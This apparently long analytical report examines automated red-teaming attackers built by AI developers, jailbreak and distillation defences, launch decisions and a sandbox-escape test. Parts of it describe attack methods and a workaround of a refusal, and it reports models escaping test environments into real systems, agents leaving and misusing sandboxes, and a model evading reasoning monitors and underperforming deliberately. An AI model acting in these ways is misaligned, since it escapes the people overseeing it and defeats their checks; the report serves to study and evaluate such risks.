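Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three and did worst. Franco used a newer, stronger attacking model against it than against the other two, which may account for some of the difference. The study covered many kinds of harm, from fraud to harassment, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's evidence that Fable 5.1 became better at protecting its hidden reasoning.

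Fable 5 did well against TAP mostly because it often declined to reply. It answered 56% of the attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among answered attempts, TAP succeeded about equally often against both models, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. But Fable 5 remained much harder to attack with persuasion, even when Franco counted only the attempts it answered.

Fixed disguises, such as putting a request into code, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. These models have become very good at resisting familiar tricks, but an attacker that could revise its approach still got through, usually after one or two revisions.

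## Why developers invest in attackers and how this affects competition

OpenAI's researchers worked on GPT-Red for more than a year, and training it took computing power that the company could have used to make its products more capable. OpenAI and Anthropic justify such work mainly on safety grounds. Attackers also help their business, in some ways that the companies mention and others that outsiders have to infer.

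### The reasons developers give

OpenAI's main complaint about human red-teaming is that it is slow. In its announcement of GPT-Red, the company says that exercises with human testers take a lot of time to design and run, which limits how quickly it can find and fix new kinds of failure. The exercises also produce too few attacks, with too little variety, to train a model on.

The case for automated attackers is strongest during training, when the model keeps changing and an attack that works may stop working within days. A contest that takes weeks to run can't supply new attacks that quickly. Price doesn't seem to be the obstacle to using human attackers. In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, which targeted finished models, people produced 8,648 successful attacks for $40,000 in prizes, or less than $5 each before the organizers' own costs.

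OpenAI also says that its older tests have become too easy. On several tests of indirect injection, its latest model resists more than 97% of the attacks. When every new model scores close to 100%, a test can't show which one is better. An attacker that adapts provides a harder test, and GPT-5.6 did much worse against GPT-Red's strongest attacks than against those in the older tests.

Developers also invest in attackers because agents read more and do more than chatbots did. "The risk surface grows and the blast radius also grows," Nikhil Kandpal, who helped create GPT-Red, told MIT Technology Review. The risk surface is all the places an attacker can get in, and the blast radius is the damage that can follow. An agent that reads three kinds of content and can take four kinds of action gives a tester 12 combinations to check, and an agent with ten of each gives 100. Kandpal's colleague Dylan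 Hunn added that OpenAI wants a system for finding new attacks to be ready before more capable models arrive.

Anthropic puts more emphasis on time, because it may have only hours or days before a launch to find what malicious users could find over months. Its Anvil announcement said, according to 智东西, that as Claude becomes more capable, these users have more reason to get around its safeguards and can do more harm if they succeed.

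There is good evidence that human testing is slow and that old tests are too easy. The shortage of time, however, is partly a commercial reason for building attackers, because developers choose their own launch dates. A company with only two days for testing could wait another month, but it would lose sales and might fall behind its rivals.

### The commercial reasons

An agent that resists attacks should be easier to sell to businesses. A travel agency, for example, might want an agent to read customers' emails and change their bookings, but not if any customer could get a free flight by hiding an instruction in a message. OpenAI says that agents need access to browsers, files and connected apps to do real work, and that this access exposes them to attack. It presents GPT-Red as a safety project, but it is fairly safe to infer that sales are also a motive.

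Another possible motive, also inferred, is that a good attacker could help a filter block fewer ordinary customers by mistake. Anthropic sets its hacking classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this band of requests the safety margin, and made it larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. If Anthropic knew more precisely where a classifier fails, it could strengthen those places and shrink the margin elsewhere.

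The best-documented commercial reason to invest in attackers is to protect a model's hidden reasoning, as Anthropic did with Anvil. Rivals could use that reasoning for distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. For example, a developer could send a strong model a million maths problems and train a small model to imitate the answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A rival can do it too, and its model learns more if it trains on the strong model's reasoning as well as its answers.

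Anthropic says that distillation attacks hurt it commercially. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said competitors could acquire powerful capabilities this way in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost, of developing them independently. It also raised a safety concern, that the copies are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. Anthropic repeated both points in October in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026).

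OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, gives the same two reasons but mentions the commercial one, intellectual property, only briefly and concentrates on safety. OpenAI argues that even harmless output can pass on dangerous skills, since a model that learns to fix software may also learn to break it. In an internal study, it trained copies of one student model on different records of a stronger model's work. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the copies trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than those trained only on summaries.

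That study supports the safety reason, although OpenAI ran it and benefits from the conclusion. It also makes the two motives hard to separate. If reasoning about ordinary programming can help someone build a hacking tool, a company would protect that reasoning whether it cared only about safety or only about its lead. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue from distillers. That doesn't show which motive it had, because a company might also give up that revenue if it expected to lose more to a cheaper copy.

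Others put more weight on competition. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all judged the distillation a breach of their terms of service because its goal was to train directly competing models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) finds it understandable that companies that have invested hundreds of billions of dollars don't want a rival to give the results away, but notes that they present the problem as a national security issue.

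Interconnects' *The distillation panic* goes further and describes distillation as a standard technique, though its use on closed models has long been a grey area. Its examples include xAI, which distilled from OpenAI's models, and the newsletter author's own Olmo models, which were trained partly on the outputs of closed models. If American developers do this to each other, calling it an attack when Chinese companies do it is partly a choice of words, although the fraudulent accounts are harder to excuse.

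### Competing claims about robustness

Anthropic said in October 2026 that its new defences had cut the data that distillers obtained by about 90% to 99%. Less than six weeks later, OpenAI published figures for its own defences against the same kind of copying. The timing alone doesn't show whether OpenAI was answering Anthropic or both were responding to the same wave of distillation that summer.

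A customer who wanted to know which company protects its reasoning better would find these figures:

| Company | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reasoning that distillers obtained in real use | Fell by about 90% to 99% |
| OpenAI | Automated attacks on reasoning from an earlier request | Success fell from 54.0% to 0.2% |
| OpenAI | Automated attacks on reasoning from the current request | Success fell from 22.9% to 0.9% |

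OpenAI's first result (a 270-fold reduction) and Anthropic's (between 10-fold and 100-fold) measure different things, so the larger figure doesn't show that OpenAI's defences are better. Suppose distillers make 1,000 attempts a day and half succeed. A new filter that lets only 5% succeed cuts successful attempts from 500 to 50 a day, a fall of 90%. If half the distillers then give up, successful attempts drop to 25 and the fall becomes 95%, although the filter is no better. Anthropic's figure includes effects like this and those of banning accounts. OpenAI's figures exclude both and also depend on how good its attacker is.

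Rivals' disclosures can still improve safety. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic says that this incident led it to review its own cybersecurity tests. It then found the three break-ins by Claude models, published them nine days after OpenAI's disclosure and encouraged other developers to do similar reviews. OpenAI's admission of failure gave Anthropic something specific to look for, whereas a claimed success rate of 0.2% gives a rival a number to beat but doesn't help it find a flaw.

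### The advantage of the largest developers

OpenAI is confident that GPT-Red is stronger than any copy someone else might build. "It's not a trivial thing that someone could easily do," Christopher Choquette-Choo, one of its creators, told MIT Technology Review. He was talking about malicious imitators, but the cost of training is as much an obstacle for a small company that wants to protect its own model.

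An agent attacker costs less to start with, since it needs no attack training. But a stronger Claude model usually makes Anvil a stronger attacker, so the companies with the best models still have an advantage. A small developer can't simply pay to use Claude as its attacker, because the safeguards that stop criminals from doing so would probably stop the developer too, unless Anthropic gave the developer special access.

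Small developers can instead use published methods, such as Google DeepMind's search attacks or the public code for RL-Hammer, or build an agent attacker from an open-weight model. These attackers would probably be weaker than GPT-Red or Anvil, but they might still find many of the flaws in a model that nobody has attacked systematically.

Developers that release their models' weights have a greater need than OpenAI to attack their models thoroughly before release, and often less money to pay for it. Anthropic can respond to a new jailbreak by retraining a classifier or closing an account. A developer of an open-weight model can do the same on its own website, but it can't force people who have downloaded the model to run a filter or switch to a more robust version.

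Distillation could let a company catch up with a leading model's ability to write code long before it matches that model's resistance to attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) warns that unauthorized distillation can reproduce a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. The Forum represents leading developers, which are among the companies that lose business to distillation, but the mechanism is plausible. A student model learns from the examples it sees, and ordinary answers about programming contain few examples of how to resist a jailbreak.

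### What faster testing buys

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model in 12 days. A round of human testing takes ten days and the repairs take two, so there is time for one round. An automated attacker cuts the testing to one day. The developer can now test and repair the model four times before the planned date, or do it once and launch nine days early.

Anthropic's published uses of Anvil are closer to the first choice. The company used Anvil to compare successive versions of its classifiers. Anvil's library of past sessions made each comparison much faster, so engineers can try more versions. Business Standard likewise describes in-house testing as a chance to find weaknesses during training, while there is still time to change a model's safety measures, rather than in a single check before launch.

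Competition pushes developers towards the second choice, launching earlier. Customers notice when a model arrives a week before a rival's, but they can't see whether its developer ran one round of tests or four. A developer could also do both, running two rounds of tests and launching six days early. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether automated testing had made the launch faster or the model safer, since the announcement would mention the testing in either case.

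Faster testing could also help after a launch. OpenAI has used attacks found by its Atlas attacker to retrain an agent that was already in public use. The sooner it finds an attack, the less time outsiders have to use it, regardless of when the company chose to launch.

### Flaws that stay open at a rival

When an internal attacker finds a flaw, its developer can fix it and tell nobody. This protects the developer's own users and keeps the attack away from criminals, but it doesn't protect users of another company's model with the same flaw.

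Some flaws affect several companies. In early July 2026, independent researchers tested a way to extract hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. They reported it to the companies, and after the companies acknowledged the report, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks. If OpenAI's attacker had found the method first and OpenAI had quietly fixed it, Anthropic and Google might have remained exposed.

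"Fake chain-of-thought" may be a case of such a delay. If OpenAI is right that GPT-Red found its version before outside researchers wrote about theirs, the company probably knew about the attack throughout the four months or so between the researchers' paper and OpenAI's announcement. It may have warned other developers privately during that time.

The harm from keeping a flaw secret varies because many attacks that work on one model don't work on another, as Meta's researchers found with RL-Hammer. A developer that finds a flaw in its own model can't know whether a rival's model shares it without testing that model or telling the rival.

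Software companies have long dealt with a similar problem. Usually, someone who finds a flaw tells the maker, waits for a repair and then publishes. Anthropic endorses this practice for software and cites the US government's view that responsible disclosure is nearly always in the national interest. The practice suits jailbreaks less well because software flaws often have a definite repair, whereas Anthropic acknowledges that some jailbreaks exploit a basic ability of the model and could take a long time to fix. Publishing one of those would help attackers for months, which is a good reason not to tell the public but a much weaker reason not to tell another developer's security team.

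### Whether this is a race towards safety

OpenAI is the main advocate of the optimistic view. It describes GPT-Red as the start of a "flywheel" for safety, in which today's models help make tomorrow's more robust. GPT-5.5 became GPT-Red, GPT-Red's attacks helped train GPT-5.6, and a later model can become a stronger attacker. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*, OpenAI already uses its models to make new ones smarter and now wants safety to improve just as fast.

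On this view, competition makes products safer. If customers prefer robust agents, each developer has a reason to spend money on building a better attacker than its rivals. The size of GPT-Red's training run is some evidence that this is happening. OpenAI says the run used an unprecedented amount of computing power for work purely on safety. But OpenAI compares the run with its largest post-training runs, so the comparison doesn't show that the company spends as much on safety as on capability overall.

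Each new generation of models also gives outside attackers better tools, especially when they can download a model and remove its safety training. OpenAI's models could therefore get steadily better at resisting GPT-Red while falling behind the best outside attackers. OpenAI can't rule this out from GPT-Red's success rates against its models.

Sceptics object that the companies are assessing their own work. Business Standard argues that in-house tests need reliable methods and, where possible, independent scrutiny, so that the results reflect how models behave. Radar Digital made a similar point about Anvil's win over human testers in biology.

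A developer that builds both the attacker and the defender can make both look good by citing a high attack success rate as evidence of the attacker's strength and a low one as evidence of the defender's safety. OpenAI's best-known figure for GPT-Red's strength comes from attacks on an older model, and its best-known figure for robustness comes from a newer one. Both tests are reasonable, but a reader who sees only these two figures learns little about how the current attacker would do against the current defender in the same scenarios.

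Comparing companies is even harder. Anvil broke the safeguards in all 24 pairs of hacking task and model endpoint, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. These results do not show that Sol is far safer than Claude, because Anvil could send thousands of messages to complete one task, whereas OpenAI's figure is an average over single attempts at a different kind of attack.

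Companies that test their own defenders have sometimes published unflattering results, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini 2.5. But they still decide which tests to run and which results to publish, and developers can compete on safety only if customers have some way to tell whose systems are safer.

### What developers share

The simplest way to compare models is to test them all against the same attackers. In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, people attacked 13 models from several companies under one set of rules. Meta used its own AI attacker to compare four models and reported that Muse Spark came third. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. A similar exchange with GPT-Red and Anvil would be much more informative than either company's figures alone, because each attacker would face a model that its builders had no reason to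 favour.

Developers also need a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has drafted a scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, working with the companies in Glasswing, its cybersecurity partnership. The scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the level:

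- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 whatever the other scores are.

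Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every security scanner can already find the flaw.

Under this method, capability gain depends on what attackers can get elsewhere, including from other companies' models. If a rival released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of Claude would add less to what attackers could already do, so the jailbreak would score lower. This is a reasonable way to measure the extra harm from one jailbreak, but it also means that one careless developer could make other developers' failures look less serious.

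Automated attackers make discoverability harder to score. A technique scores zero if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted person who reported it keeps it confidential. A jailbreak that Anvil found in three hours and Anthropic kept secret would presumably score zero because it is confidential, even though an outsider with a similar attacker might find it just as quickly.

The scale is an early draft, and Anthropic has asked other companies, researchers and governments for criticism. It covers only hacking, so it can't be used to rate the biology jailbreaks that Anvil found or the prompt injections that GPT-Red focuses on. Anthropic has also opened a programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5.

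Cooperation against distillation is further along. OpenAI shares what it calls indicators of compromise with other model providers, according to Asianet Newsable. These are traces of an attack, such as details of the accounts or networks behind it, that help another company recognize the same attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI disrupted a campaign that it linked to people associated with Moonshot, and it also passed its findings to the Frontier Model Forum and to governments, Tom's Hardware reports.

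Developers have an incentive to share this kind of information, because someone OpenAI bans can open an account with Anthropic the next day, and both companies lose if the copying succeeds. Sharing a working jailbreak is riskier, because a leak could expose the users of the company that found it. The company that receives the jailbreak also benefits from an expensive attacker it didn't pay for.

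## How internal attacks enter release decisions

When an internal attacker breaks a model that is nearly ready for release, the developer must decide whether to retrain the model, strengthen the filters around it, limit who may use it, postpone the launch or accept the risk. OpenAI has described in some detail how it made these decisions for GPT-5.6, which it released to the public on 9 July 2026.

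### From attack to launch: GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and ran the large automated search for universal jailbreaks against the model and its safeguards together. It used the best jailbreak from that search to decide what to strengthen, and that jailbreak no longer worked after the changes.

OpenAI made many of the changes outside the model. It improved its filters' coverage of the universal jailbreaks the search had found and added a new kind of filter that monitors patterns inside the model as it writes an answer. If the patterns suggest that something harmful is coming, the system pauses the answer while a second check decides whether to block it. A developer can add a filter like this without retraining the model, which makes it easier to respond to an attack found shortly before a launch.

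Outside testers began work on 3 June, five weeks before the public launch. OpenAI counted a jailbreak as universal if it produced forbidden answers to several test requests. It then tried the promising jailbreaks on long hacking tasks, because it cares most about attacks that keep working over many steps.

OpenAI put its evidence into an internal report on the safeguards. Its Safety Advisory Group used the report to make a recommendation, and the company then decided that the safeguards were good enough for a general release. The system card, OpenAI's public account of the model's safety, summarizes the report without the details that might help attackers.

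OpenAI makes this judgement under its Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by how much harm they could help someone do. In biology, for example, a model reaches the "High" level if it could help a novice make and use a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI treated all three versions of GPT-5.6 as High in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity. The company then had to show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its evidence includes the results of internal attacks.

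OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview and kept testing it. At the general release, it reserved some sensitive abilities for vetted users. For example, a security company that has verified its identity can get more help analysing malicious software than an ordinary user can. If an internal attacker keeps getting past the safeguards around one ability, the developer can restrict that ability and launch everything else on time.

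OpenAI also considered the model's benefits. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so the company argued that broad access would help defenders more than attackers. Another company with the same attack results could disagree and delay the release.

The GPT-5.6 system card did not include GPT-Red's results against the model at launch. OpenAI added them on 3 August, 25 days later. It may have had the figures before the launch, but customers who adopted the model in July couldn't take them into account.

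### The missing pass mark

OpenAI gives no attack success rate above which it would have held GPT-5.6 back. It says its models must meet a "safety bar" but doesn't give a number for it. Before the launch, it estimated that forbidden sexual content would appear in 0.07% of Sol's replies, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5, and concluded that Sol still met the bar. Outsiders can't tell whether Sol would also have met it at 0.1%.

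The results for OpenAI's safety monitor, which checks conversations for dangerous content, raise the same question. On examples OpenAI chose for their difficulty, the monitor caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases and 80.6% of the dangerous hacking cases. OpenAI has other safeguards behind the monitor for cases it misses. The figures are useful for comparing one version with the next, but they don't show how low the score could have gone before OpenAI would have delayed the launch.

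OpenAI clearly did not require the model to be free of universal jailbreaks before launch, since it launched even though the UK's AI Security Institute had kept finding them. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort. The institute often needed only hours to find one. An ordinary attacker without the institute's inside information would probably need longer, but nobody has measured how much.

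A single pass mark can be misleading because the result depends on the attacker as well as the model. Suppose a developer promises not to launch a model if its internal attacker succeeds in more than 5% of attempts. It could keep the promise by making the model more robust, but also by testing with last year's attacker. If it used a stronger attacker for every release, a safer model might fail where an earlier one had passed. The promise would have to specify the attacker, the scenarios and the number of attempts.

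A developer could still choose those details and a maximum attack success rate before each round of testing, then publish them with the result. It might have a good reason to launch a model that exceeded the maximum, but outsiders would know that it had not kept to its own limit.

### Earlier checks for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

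A model this capable could do damage before it is released, while the developer's own staff are using it. OpenAI therefore added an evaluation of the model's behaviour that must be completed before staff can use the model. But the evaluation concerns what the model might do by itself, and OpenAI doesn't say what result would prevent internal use.

OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, to check that old weaknesses hadn't returned, and against new ones from its latest internal attackers. The new jailbreaks are the harder test, as Google DeepMind found with Gemini 2.5, but OpenAI's overview gives no success rate for them.

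OpenAI reports that, on a separate set of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share of requests not refused therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, or by a factor of almost five. This is good evidence of progress, but only on that set of jailbreaks.

Astra also got worse in one respect. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their reasoning, and Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. If a future internal attacker built from such a model held back, as Astra did on some internal red-teaming tasks, it would be harder to catch.

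OpenAI disclosed this problem and launched Astra anyway. It said that it had found the evasion mainly in tests where the model was asked to do it, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules overall. It also extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes the release as phased, with access depending on how much OpenAI trusts the user.

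### Anthropic's goal for its own attacker

In February 2026, nine months before it published its account of Anvil, Anthropic made better red-teaming a public goal. According to its *Previous goals*, the company aimed to have, by 1 January 2027, an internal way of finding jailbreaks that matched or exceeded the combined ability of everyone in its bug bounty. It expected to need a lot of automation and had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. In the longer term, it hoped to stay ahead of government-backed attackers, who might have large teams working on getting past its safeguards.

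Anthropic recorded the goal as completed on 6 October 2026 and removed it from its Frontier Safety Roadmap on 19 October. Its evidence was the biology test that Anvil won in 23 of 24 pairs.

The goal required a report on whether the company's internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty, and Anthropic also judged this itself. In its October update, it concluded that they were and named no outside reviewer.

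The goal covered classifiers for both chemical and biological weapons, but the published comparison covers only the biological ones. Anthropic compared Anvil with the best human jailbreak for each pair, which is a reasonable way to measure the participants' combined ability. But the comparison did not account for the variety of strategies, and people had tried a wider range than Anvil.

Meeting the goal doesn't show that any model was safe to release. Anvil outperformed people by finding more severe failures in Anthropic's classifiers. A developer with a strong attacker and a weak defender could easily meet a goal like this one.

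Nothing in the roadmap would have stopped Anthropic from releasing a model if it had missed the deadline for this goal. Anthropic says the roadmap may change, but that it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. The AI blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the company's wider safety policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He gives more weight to the company's regular risk reports and to the points at which its leaders and board can veto a major advance.

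Anthropic sometimes acknowledges that it fell short. On the day it removed the red-teaming goal, it retired another goal and admitted that it had tested its arguments for Claude's good behaviour less extensively than intended. But it didn't replace the red-teaming goal with a harder one. The October roadmap has no target for how good Anvil should become or how well a classifier should resist it.

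### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led to Claude Fable 5 going offline three days after its release. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners working on cybersecurity.

On 12 June, the US government placed both models under export controls, which restrict who can receive or use a technology. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

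The software developer Simon Willison ran a program that sent Fable 5 a message about once a minute. The program stopped getting replies at 9:59 pm Eastern time, less than five hours after Anthropic received the order. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after about 18 days offline. Some US organizations got Mythos 5 back earlier, after the government approved their access on 26 June.

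Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report and disputed that it described a jailbreak. In the account Willison quotes, the researchers used code with known flaws and code in which they had planted new ones. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris argued that defenders do this work every day, and that Anthropic couldn't remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. She had received the report from Anthropic but said the company wasn't paying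 her.

Anthropic accepted that the technique bypassed a safeguard but argued that it gave attackers nothing new. It found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. At least eight other models could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but anyone with the report and access to those models could check it.

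The demonstration is still the hardest part of the case to dismiss. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its hacking classifiers were meant to block. The list classes finding flaws that other models can already find as low-risk and developing exploits as high-risk. By that standard, the classifiers should probably have stopped the demonstration, even though it was harmless in practice.

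The government's reasoning is less clear. In its statement that day, Anthropic said that the order gave no details of the security concern and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. Willison also quotes an Axios report in which an anonymous source suggested that the government might be satisfied if Anthropic became less dismissive of its concerns. That is weak evidence about why the government acted, but it is consistent with the fact that no one had published a test that Fable 5 failed.

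Anthropic's main change to the model's safeguards before its return was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and Fable 5 then passes those requests to the older Opus 4.8.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI found both versions extraordinarily strong. If so, the change probably removed little risk, while programmers got more refusals.

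A better internal attacker might not have prevented the suspension. Anthropic values Anvil for finding severe jailbreaks, and an attacker searching for those would be unlikely to pursue a technique that produced routine security work. Even if Anvil had found the technique first, Anthropic might have judged it too minor to fix. A more thorough search could not have settled the disagreement between the company and the government over how serious the find was.

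GPT-5.6 makes the lack of a common standard more obvious. Its general release came eight days after Fable 5 returned, even though the British institute's universal jailbreaks look more serious than Amazon's technique. Two differences might justify the outcome. The British institute reported its findings to OpenAI privately, giving the company time to respond before the launch, whereas Fable 5 was already in public use. Anthropic also described the model underneath Fable 5 as better at hacking than any other. But the contrast suggests that who reports a jailbreak, when and to whom can matter as much as how dangerous it is.

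### Siren: testing whether an agent stays where it should

Anthropic also tests for failures that can happen without an attacker. Its Siren test, announced on 24 November 2026, measures whether an AI agent will leave its sandbox (the closed environment it works in) when it has the chance. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the systems of real organizations during tests that summer. Siren can affect a release in the same way as an internal attacker, though it isn't one, because its traps don't adapt to the model's responses. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic Siren* reports that Anthropic has used the test to evaluate new models since Claude Haiku 5.5.

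In the test described in Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, researchers built 26 sandboxes, each with an easily found flaw, so that the result would depend on the agent's choices and not on its hacking skill. The agent gets a routine maintenance job, which is sometimes impossible to finish from inside the sandbox, while something useful, such as a login, is outside. Some messages tell the agent that the job is urgent, but none gives it permission to leave. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), an agent that gets out lands in a second sandbox, where it can't do real damage.

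Six models went through more than 1,700 scenarios without the protections that customers' versions have. The four newest looked outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They misused what they found in 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. Punto Informatico mistakenly presents the lowest figures, which are rates of misuse, as the rate at which the new models left the sandbox. A developer that wanted a pass mark would have to decide whether to count looking outside the sandbox or misusing what was found, since a model could look very safe on one measure and rather unsafe on the other.

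The newest models were also more likely to suspect a test. They mentioned the possibility in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. Anthropic's researchers don't know how much of the models' caution came from this suspicion, so the models may be less cautious when they don't suspect a test. Oscar O'Rahilly, who co-led the work, told Wired that extra training on following rules could be a main reason for the improvement, according to ETV Bharat.

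Anthropic found that models left the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when their instructions described it and set out six rules. With these instructions, the newest models left in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, though Mythos 5 still left in nearly a quarter. In a separate experiment, giving agents a way to report the flaw to the people in charge of the sandbox reduced escapes by 7 to 33 percentage points.

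These results suggest that a developer whose model does badly can ship it with better instructions instead of delaying it. The protection is weaker if customers write their own instructions and leave out the rules. Anthropic has also used Siren to adjust the automatic mode of Claude Code, its programming tool. This mode checks each command before it runs so that the user doesn't have to approve every step.

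### Who can check a developer's attacker

Outside testers usually examine the defender, as the UK institute and CAISI did, so they check the developer's own attacker only indirectly. If outsiders quickly find a serious jailbreak that the internal search missed, the search wasn't thorough enough. If they find nothing, either the model is robust or both groups missed the same weakness.

To check directly, a reviewer would need access to the attacker. The reviewer could then try it on a filter with a known flaw, or check how the developer had graded its successes, which is still an open question for Anvil's hacking test.

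Embedded evaluators might be able to do this. These are independent reviewers who work inside a company with deeper access to its models and internal information than outside testers normally get. Anthropic has committed to having them, and in its roadmap it promises to propose a policy by 15 December 2026 on who should pay them, what they should see and how to protect their independence. Evaluators who can run Anvil would not have to trust the developer's grading, as they would if they saw only finished reports. The roadmap doesn't specify whether their access will include Anvil.

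After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic also promised the US government more access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. Officials will get these models and their safeguards before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's technical staff. The company will also tell the government about significant jailbreaks and let it test the fixes. The promises don't give the government a right to inspect Anthropic's internal attacker or to block a launch.

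Outside testing has its own risks. Testers often need a model with its safeguards switched off to find out what it can do, and the three break-ins by Claude models happened during tests of hacking ability. Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet certain conditions before they run an unreleased model without its hacking safeguards. This precaution is sensible, but it also gives Anthropic more control over who can test its models.

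Most of these arrangements are voluntary. Anthropic has called for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers, with a transparent process for government involvement in releases. In the European Union, the AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, though it sets no maximum success rate for the attacks. The US government took Fable 5 offline using export controls, which restrict who can receive a technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this an escalation in the use of those controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need a way to check their users' nationality. Such a check might have kept Fable 5 available to Americans, but it would not have made the model harder to jailbreak.

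## How attackers could spread or be misused

OpenAI has published a paper on GPT-Red by Wallace and colleagues, but it won't release the model. In its announcement, OpenAI describes its automated attackers as internal-only and says that keeping GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys keeps the attacker's malicious abilities away from people who would misuse them. Customers can't send messages to GPT-Red, so they can't jailbreak it or train a copy on its answers.

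Withholding GPT-Red also keeps it away from people who would use it well. A company that sells an AI travel agent, for example, might want to know whether GPT-Red could get free flights out of it. OpenAI's test on the office vending machine suggests a compromise, in which OpenAI ran the attacks itself and told Andon Labs what it found, so Andon Labs could work on repairs without having the attacker. OpenAI could offer the same service to other companies, although it would then know how to break their products.

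An attacker that stays in-house can still cause harm. Someone could steal it, an insider could misuse it, or the attacks it has found could leak. Outsiders could build their own version. The attacker could also do damage by itself during a test.

### Theft of the attacker

GPT-Red is a set of weights, so a thief could copy it as a file, and OpenAI could not switch the copy off. The thief would also get a capable general model, because OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5.

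If GPT-Red were stolen, it would probably be less effective for the thief than for OpenAI, because the thief couldn't test draft attacks on a commercial product as freely.

OpenAI has also trained GPT-5.6 to resist GPT-Red, so someone who stole GPT-Red would have more success against other targets. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red finds working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. Apart from the vending machine, their tests covered only OpenAI's models, so outsiders can't tell how much damage GPT-Red could do to products built on Claude or Gemini.

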